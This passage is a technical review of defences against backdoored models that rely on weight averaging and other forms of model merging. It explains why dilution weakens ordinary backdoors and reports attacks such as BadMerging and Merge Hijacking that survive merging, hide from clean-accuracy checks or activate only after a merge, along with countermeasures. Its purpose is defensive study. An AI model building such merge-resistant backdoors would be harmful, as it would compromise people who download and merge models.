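Li and colleagues' tests with three backdoored SST-2 models fill the gap between two and five models in the 2024 results, at least for RoBERTa-large. Averaging the three models left attack success rates between 9.2% and 20.7% across combinations. The mean was 14.3%, compared with 40.2% for pairs and a floor of 8.9%. The first helper removed about 65% of the excess over the floor, and the second brought the total to about 94%.

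Module switching hardly improved on that, with a mean of 13.8%, and it did slightly worse than averaging for the combination of BadNet, InsertSent and LWS. Averaging is simpler and seems good enough for a defender with two suitable helpers whose backdoors differ.

### Shared backdoors and different target labels

Extra helpers dilute a backdoor only if they don't carry it themselves. Models might share a backdoor because two people fine-tuned on the same poisoned public dataset, or because one attacker uploaded several models. Li and colleagues tested this with sets of four SST-2 models. Each set contained two pairs, and the models in each pair shared a backdoor.

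| Models merged | WAG ASR (%) | Module switching ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two BadNet + two InsertSent | 31.9 | 20.5 |
| Two BadNet + two LWS | 62.2 | 55.7 |
| Two BadNet + two Syntactic | 46.4 | 33.3 |

Averaging four models worked no better than averaging two, and every ASR matched that of the corresponding two-model merge to the decimal. Exact copies would give this result, because (A + A + B + B)/4 is the same as (A + B)/2. Separately trained models with the same trigger would differ, so averaging might do a little better or worse on them. In either case, the ASR depends mainly on the share of the merged models that carry a given backdoor. Switching helped on average, but it raised the ASR for LWS from 50.3% to 60.3%.

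Unlike the 2024 tests, Li and colleagues also merged models whose backdoors had different target labels: a BadNet model that targets "negative" and an InsertSent model that targets "positive". Averaging left ASRs of 47.2% and 71.2%, compared with 56.3% and 7.4% when the target was the same. On CIFAR-10, however, different targets gave lower ASRs than a common one. With one pair per dataset, it is hard to say whether different targets make averaging less reliable in general.

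Another test merged two BadNet models that shared a trigger but had opposite targets. The ASR was 78.0% for "negative" and 2.4% for "positive". One attack therefore still succeeded most of the time, although the average was only 40.2%. Switching reduced the ASR for "negative" to 38.7% but raised it for "positive" to 16.0%.

### Merging clean knowledge into larger models

*Lethe*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by a separate group, Chen, Sun and colleagues, has the most favourable results for a single helper. The defender has paid an outside company to fine-tune a language model and suspects that the company added a backdoor. Because the defender still has the training data, Lethe can train a helper instead of searching for one. It fine-tunes the original base model using LoRA and about 10% of the data, then merges the result with the suspect model. It also adds dictionary definitions of keywords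 to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

The tests covered five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, including Llama-2 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Some attacks poisoned the training data and others edited the weights directly. After merging alone, the ASR was 13% or less in all 50 combinations of model, attack and classification dataset, most of which had started above 70%. In chat tests, where the attacker wants harmful or manipulated answers, the highest remaining ASR was 17%. The definitions alone did little, and one attack on Llama-2 still worked 98% of the time. Clean accuracy usually stayed about the same or improved, although merging alone lowered it from 66% to 49% in one test on the first Llama model.

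Chen, Sun and colleagues compared merging rules on Llama-2, but did not compare Lethe with the 2024 method of averaging several models. One rule was a linear combination, which is the same as WAG when both models have equal shares. Over nine tests it left an average ASR of 1.7%, compared with 4.5% for SLERP, which moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc, and 8.1% for TIES. They chose SLERP because the linear rule was less stable across models. The figures appear to include the added definitions, so they are not a test of averaging alone, but simple averaging doesn't look worse here.

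It is unclear why one helper does so much better in this setting. Matching data partly explains it, but Li and colleagues' benign helpers also had matching data and still left BadNet at 39.3%. The type of attack may also matter. Several of these attacks change only a small part of the model, and another works only when several trigger words appear together, which may make it easier to disrupt. Arora and colleagues' best single-helper results also came from generative models.

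### The price of suitable helpers

Arora and colleagues call the protection a "cost-free bonus", which is fair for someone who already planned to merge several models to improve accuracy. Anyone else has to obtain the helpers first. The later methods mostly replace that requirement with a need for data.

| Method | Helpers | Data | Computing time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAG | Two or more, trained on the same task | None | 10 seconds |
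| GMS | One | Part of the suspect's training data | 4 minutes |
| Module switching | One or more | 20 to 50 clean examples per class | 2.6 hours once per architecture, then 16 seconds per merge and under a minute to choose a candidate |
| Lethe | None to find; it trains one | About 10% of the training data, clean | 19 to 34 minutes on Llama-2 |

Helpers are harder to find for some tasks than for others. Besides the BERT models for SST-2, Tong and colleagues counted 74 versions of LLaMA-7B trained on the same dataset. But SST-2 is a standard benchmark, and a company that sorts its own customer complaints may find no public model with the same labels. Chen, Sun and colleagues call this a weakness of the 2024 method, and Li and colleagues describe the usual requirement of three to six models as a heavy burden.

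A defender can measure the merged model's clean accuracy but not its ASR, because measuring ASR requires knowing the trigger. So the defender can't tell whether one helper was enough or whether two of the helpers share the suspect's backdoor. Adding more helpers from unrelated sources is a sensible precaution, but it makes the search longer.

Training a helper avoids having to find one, and Chen, Sun and colleagues show that the clean training data can be synthetic. With 1,600 examples written by GPT-5, Lethe reduced one attack's success rate on Llama-2 from 100% to 6.7%, but clean accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 92.9% with real examples. Whether merging is worthwhile then depends on how much accuracy the suspect model adds to the clean helper's, and their tables don't give the helper's own accuracy.

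## Why averaging weakens a backdoor, and attacks that survive it

In Arora and colleagues' explanation, each backdoor is present in only a minority of the merged models, so the other models outweigh it. Expressing this argument in task vectors lets us check how far it holds.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose the suspect model's task vector has two parts, τ_p = s_p + b, where s_p is the ordinary skill and b is the change that creates the backdoor. If the helpers have skills s_1 to s_(n−1) and nothing resembling b, averaging gives

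W′ = W_0 + (1/n)(s_p + s_1 + … + s_(n−1)) + b/n.

If one of n averaged models has a backdoor contribution b, the merged model has b/n, or kb/n if k of the models share the backdoor. This fits the tests in which a backdoor shared by two of four models did as much damage as a backdoor in one of two.

Averaging divides each model's skill by n as well, but all n models contribute to the sum. How much skill survives depends on how well their changes agree. Cosine similarity measures this: it is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two unrelated ones. Take n vectors of length 1, where every pair has cosine c. The squared length of their mean is the sum of all n² cosines divided by n². Of these, n compare a vector with itself and equal 1, and the other n(n−1) equal c, so

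length of the mean = √((1 + (n−1)c)/n).

*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) measured a cosine of 0.56 between task vectors from the same task, sorting the small photographs in CIFAR100 into 100 classes. The table uses that value and sets the backdoor's starting length to 1 as well.

| Models merged | Length of the ordinary skill | Length of an unshared backdoor |
|---|---|---|
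| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

However many models join, the skill never shrinks below √c, about 0.75, because all the models share that part. This is only an illustration, since the cosine comes from image models, the 2024 experiments mostly used text models, and a real network doesn't cleanly separate skill from backdoor. It also applies only to averaging weights, because diluting poisoned training data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) raised a model's rate of German replies to a trigger name from 0% to 72% by adding 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones.

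The arithmetic agrees with the main 2024 result, in which merging six models brought the attack success rate (ASR) of most attacks close to the benign floor. It can't explain the results with one helper. Merging a BadNet model with either the SST-2 or the IMDB helper left half of b, but the SST-2 helper lowered the ASR considerably and the IMDB helper barely changed it.

### From weights to answers

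A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so a backdoor weakened by averaging model weights still works if its target label outscores the correct one.

Li and colleagues use a simplified network with two layers, U and V, and no non-linear step between them, so its output for an input x is VUx. Fine-tuning model i adds ΔU_i to the first layer and ΔV_i to the second. Li and colleagues leave out the product of the two updates, which they found to be small. Under these assumptions, averaging the weights of n models gives exactly the mean of their outputs.

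Merging then resembles a vote weighted by confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a triggered positive review the backdoored model scores "negative" 8 points above "positive", while each helper scores "positive" 3 points above "negative". With one helper, the mean is 2.5 points towards "negative", and the attack works. It still works with two helpers, but with three the mean is 0.25 points towards "positive". If each helper scored "positive" only 1 point higher than "negative", stopping the attack would take nine helpers.

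The IMDB helper may have done so little because it had trained on long reviews and was perhaps less confident about SST-2's single sentences. The backdoored model was probably much more confident, and GMS uses high confidence to pick out poisoned examples. This is a conjecture, but it would make "minority" a slightly misleading word for the backdoored model, because one confident model can outweigh several less confident ones.

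Deep networks follow the midpoint rule only roughly. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, give a bound on the error when two models fine-tuned from the same base are mixed in shares 1−α and α. The features of the mixed model differ from the same mixture of the two models' features by at most

α(1−α) λ_max ‖δ‖² / 2,

where δ is the difference between the two sets of weights and λ_max limits how sharply the network's output curves between them. The bound is largest for an equal mix, and it grows with the square of the distance between the models, which is usually small for homologous ones.

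### What the two-layer theorem proves

Li and colleagues use the two-layer network to argue that switching modules should disrupt backdoors more than averaging does. Their proof is short. For two backdoored models i and j, let

p = V(ΔU_j − ΔU_i)x and q = (ΔV_j − ΔV_i)Ux.

These are the parts of the difference between the models' outputs that come from the first and second layers. The whole difference is p + q. The averaged model's output lies halfway, at a distance of ½‖p + q‖ from each original, so the two distances add up to ‖p + q‖. A switched model with its first layer from i and its second from j differs from model i by q and from model j by p, which makes a total of ‖p‖ + ‖q‖. By the triangle inequality,

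‖p + q‖ ≤ ‖p‖ + ‖q‖,

so the switched model is at least as far from the two originals, taken together, as the average is.

The theorem concerns distance between outputs, not ASR. A model can move away from both originals without moving towards the right label. Also, p and q include everything fine-tuning changed, including useful skills. The two possible switched models have the same total distance, ‖p‖ + ‖q‖, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either, although Li and colleagues take it as a reason to choose carefully between them.

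They supported the theorem with 1,000 simulated networks, in which the switched models ended up further from the backdoor direction than the averaged models. But the simulated "backdoors" were random matrices, with no triggers or labels. Their tests on real classifiers are better evidence for switching, which usually beat averaging in those tests.

### Measuring the backdoor component

Pawlak and colleagues estimate b by fine-tuning one model on clean data and another on the same task with a backdoor, then subtracting the first model's weights from the second's. They call the difference a **backdoor vector**. The estimate is imperfect because two separately trained models have somewhat different weights even when neither has a backdoor.

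They then added the vector back to the clean model, multiplied by a factor λ, so that λ = 0 gives the clean model and λ = 1 gives the backdoored one. ASR rose sharply as λ increased, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. We would expect a steep rise from the voting picture, because the attack mostly fails while the correct label is ahead, then succeeds on many inputs once the backdoor overtakes it. A small change in the suspect model's share can therefore change ASR a lot near that point but very little elsewhere.

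In the most direct test of dilution, Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones for the same task, each weighted at 0.1. All the models came from CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. ImageNet100 is a set of photographs in 100 classes. In the table, "strengthened" means they combined several backdoor vectors for the attack into one.

| Backdoor in one of ten models | ASR on CIFAR100 (%) | ASR on ImageNet100 (%) |
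|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| BadNets, strengthened | 12.2 | 29.5 |
| BadMerging | 27.3 | 84.0 |
| BadMerging, strengthened | 97.2 | 99.99 |

BadNets is the image counterpart of the rare-word attack and uses a small fixed patch as its trigger. Merging with nine clean helpers removed it completely, consistent with the 2024 finding. In the other rows, the attackers expected the merge, and the same nine helpers were often not enough to remove the backdoor.

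The strengthened version of BadNets did better still in merges of six models weighted 0.2 each, reaching 100% ASR on both datasets. Those weights add up to 1.2, so the backdoor's share was slightly larger than in a true average. Even so, an old and simple trigger can survive merging with five clean models if the attacker makes the backdoor component strong enough to withstand the division by n.

### Triggers that exploit the base model

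BadMerging, by contrast, resists dilution because its trigger exploits a weakness that the pre-trained model had before anyone poisoned it. Averaging leaves the base W_0 at full strength, and clean helpers can have the same weakness because they start from the same base.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack in *BadMerging*. When they merged clean models for five other tasks, with no contribution from the attacker, the trigger alone still worked on 96.4% of CIFAR100 images. ASR fell to 18.2% when they included a clean CIFAR100 model in the merge, but was 98.1% when they used the attacker's CIFAR100 model instead. Clean training on the task therefore repairs much of the weakness, and the attacker's model prevents that repair.

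If so, helpers trained on the suspect's own task should give the best protection. Pawlak and colleagues' six-model merges support this on CIFAR100, where BadMerging's ASR was 34.9% with five same-task helpers and 99.9% with helpers for five other tasks. On ImageNet100, however, same-task helpers only lowered it to 97.0%. A benign floor measured with an ordinary trigger would not reveal this kind of attack.

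### BadMerging's results

In Zhang, Chi and colleagues' threat model, the attacker supplies one model and knows neither the other models nor the merging rule. Their main experiments merged models for six image tasks, including recognizing cars, traffic signs and pets. BadNets had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% before merging. After merging by task arithmetic, which adds up the task vectors with a fixed weight, its ASR was 5.0% on CIFAR100 and 1.1% on ImageNet100, while BadMerging's was 98.1% and 99.98%. Across five merging methods, BadMerging's ASR never fell below 96%, and the merged models' clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points.

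The attack can also affect tasks that the attacker's model was never trained for. In one test, a malicious CIFAR100 model caused the merged model to misclassify between 92.9% and 99.1% of triggered images of other road signs as stop signs, depending on the merging method.

Merging more models helped a little. BadMerging's attack success rate (ASR) was 100% with two tasks and 92.5% with eight. But Zhang, Chi and colleagues gave every task vector a weight of 0.3 regardless of how many they merged, so the backdoored model's weight did not shrink as it would in an average. These figures therefore don't show how many other models a defender using weight averaging (WAG) would need.

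A separate experiment averaged models for a single task. As the number of models grew, the older attacks' success rates soon dropped to zero, while BadMerging's declined but stayed above 90%. Pawlak and colleagues reported a much lower rate of 27.3% on CIFAR100, possibly in part because of the target class. Zhang, Chi and colleagues' default target was "aquarium fish", whereas Pawlak and colleagues averaged over five aquatic mammals, such as beaver and otter, that a classifier might easily confuse with one another. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points. BadMerging clearly survives merging better than ordinary backdoors, but how well it survives same-task averaging is less certain than the 2024 paper alone suggests.

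### Merge Hijacking and language models

BadMerging doesn't carry over directly to language models. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried it on Llama-3-8B in *Merge Hijacking*, and its attack success rate was 0% both before and after merging. They designed their own attack for language models, which uses a rare word as the trigger and a fixed word as the output.

Yuan and colleagues merged three versions of Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned on a different task: QNLI, MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same) and detecting hate speech in tweets. The attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets fell from 100% to 0% under all four merging methods. Merge Hijacking kept an ASR of 91.8% to 100%, on the two clean models' tasks as well as the attacker's. Clean accuracy fell by one to three points on MRPC and barely changed on the other tasks. Merge Hijacking's ASR was also above 90% with Mistral-7B and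 Qwen-7B.

Merge Hijacking still depends on the malicious model's share of the merge. In a three-model merge, the attack success rate (ASR) was low when that share was small but high when it was 0.2. ASR was also 100% in merges of two to six tasks. If those merges used equal shares, each model in a six-model merge had a share of 0.17, so a defender would need more than five other models to dilute the attack. ASR also varied with the trigger. It was about 87% with a sentence, 78% with a grammatical pattern and 54% with an unusual character.

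Unlike the 2024 tests, the main experiments in Merge Hijacking combined models trained for different tasks. A helper that was never trained to compare sentences probably does little to counteract a backdoor's wrong answers on that task. The experiments show that a backdoor in a language model can survive ordinary multi-task merging, but they are weaker evidence about merging with five helpers that were all trained on the suspect's task.

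Attackers can't make the backdoor component as large as they like, because this damages the model they want people to download. Yuan and colleagues also tested LoBAM, an earlier attack on image models. At its stronger setting, it had an ASR of 100% after merging, but the malicious model scored 0% on its own task before merging, so anyone who tried it would have noticed. Merge Hijacking avoids most of this damage, so checking clean accuracy is much less useful against it.

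Merging can even activate a backdoor that was dormant in a model that passed inspection, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*.

### Defenders' replies

Some defences act after the merge. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each input, which often removed the trigger but left an ASR of 38% to 45%. Further fine-tuning on 100 clean examples per task left ASR at 100%, even with pruning. A third method, CleanGen, compares the model's output with that of a reference model and replaces suspicious words. It reduced ASR to 0% when the attacker wanted the model to output a fixed word, but accuracy on hate speech fell from 84.8% to 56.8%. When the attacker wanted a wrong label, ASR stayed at about 70%.

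Pawlak and colleagues propose subtracting a backdoor vector from the merged weights. The defender doesn't know the attacker's vector, but can build a simple backdoor with a known trigger, such as a white square, and subtract a multiple of its vector instead. This relies on different backdoors changing the weights in similar ways. The cosine similarity between BadNets and BadMerging vectors was 0.50 to 0.67, so subtracting one should remove part of the other.

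The table shows the effect of subtracting half of such a vector from ten-model merges. The strengthened attack here combines four backdoor vectors.

| Attack | CIFAR100 ASR, before → after (%) | ImageNet100 ASR, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadMerging | 27.3 → 11.1 | 84.0 → 50.7 |
| BadMerging, strengthened | 92.0 → 64.9 | 99.9 → 99.1 |

Clean accuracy fell by about 0.7 points in each case. Subtraction takes little compute and noticeably weakens the standard attack, but it hardly affected the strengthened one on ImageNet100. Pawlak and colleagues describe it as a baseline for further work. They tested only image classifiers, so it is not yet known whether text backdoors are similar enough for subtraction to work.

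Zhu and colleagues object that subtraction edits weights directly, although the weights that carry a backdoor often serve the ordinary task too. Their alternative, Linear Feature Path Minimization, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It trains an extra model to resist backdoors and merges that in:

W″ = W_0 + (1−α)τ_merged + ατ_anti,

where τ_merged is the task vector of the merged model, τ_anti is that of the extra model, and α sets the balance between them.

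To train the extra model, the defender needs a dataset but not the attacker's trigger. The defender finds changes to the network's internal features that imitate a trigger's effect, and trains the model to give the right answer despite them. The training covers the whole range of mixtures between the two models, so protection doesn't depend on choosing one particular value of α. *From Parameters to Feature Space* reports strong protection with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

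This helper model is, in effect, trained to favour the right label when something like a trigger is present. An ordinary helper also dilutes the backdoor and favours the right label, but it has no training for that situation. The trained helper needs the data and training that the 2024 method was meant to avoid.
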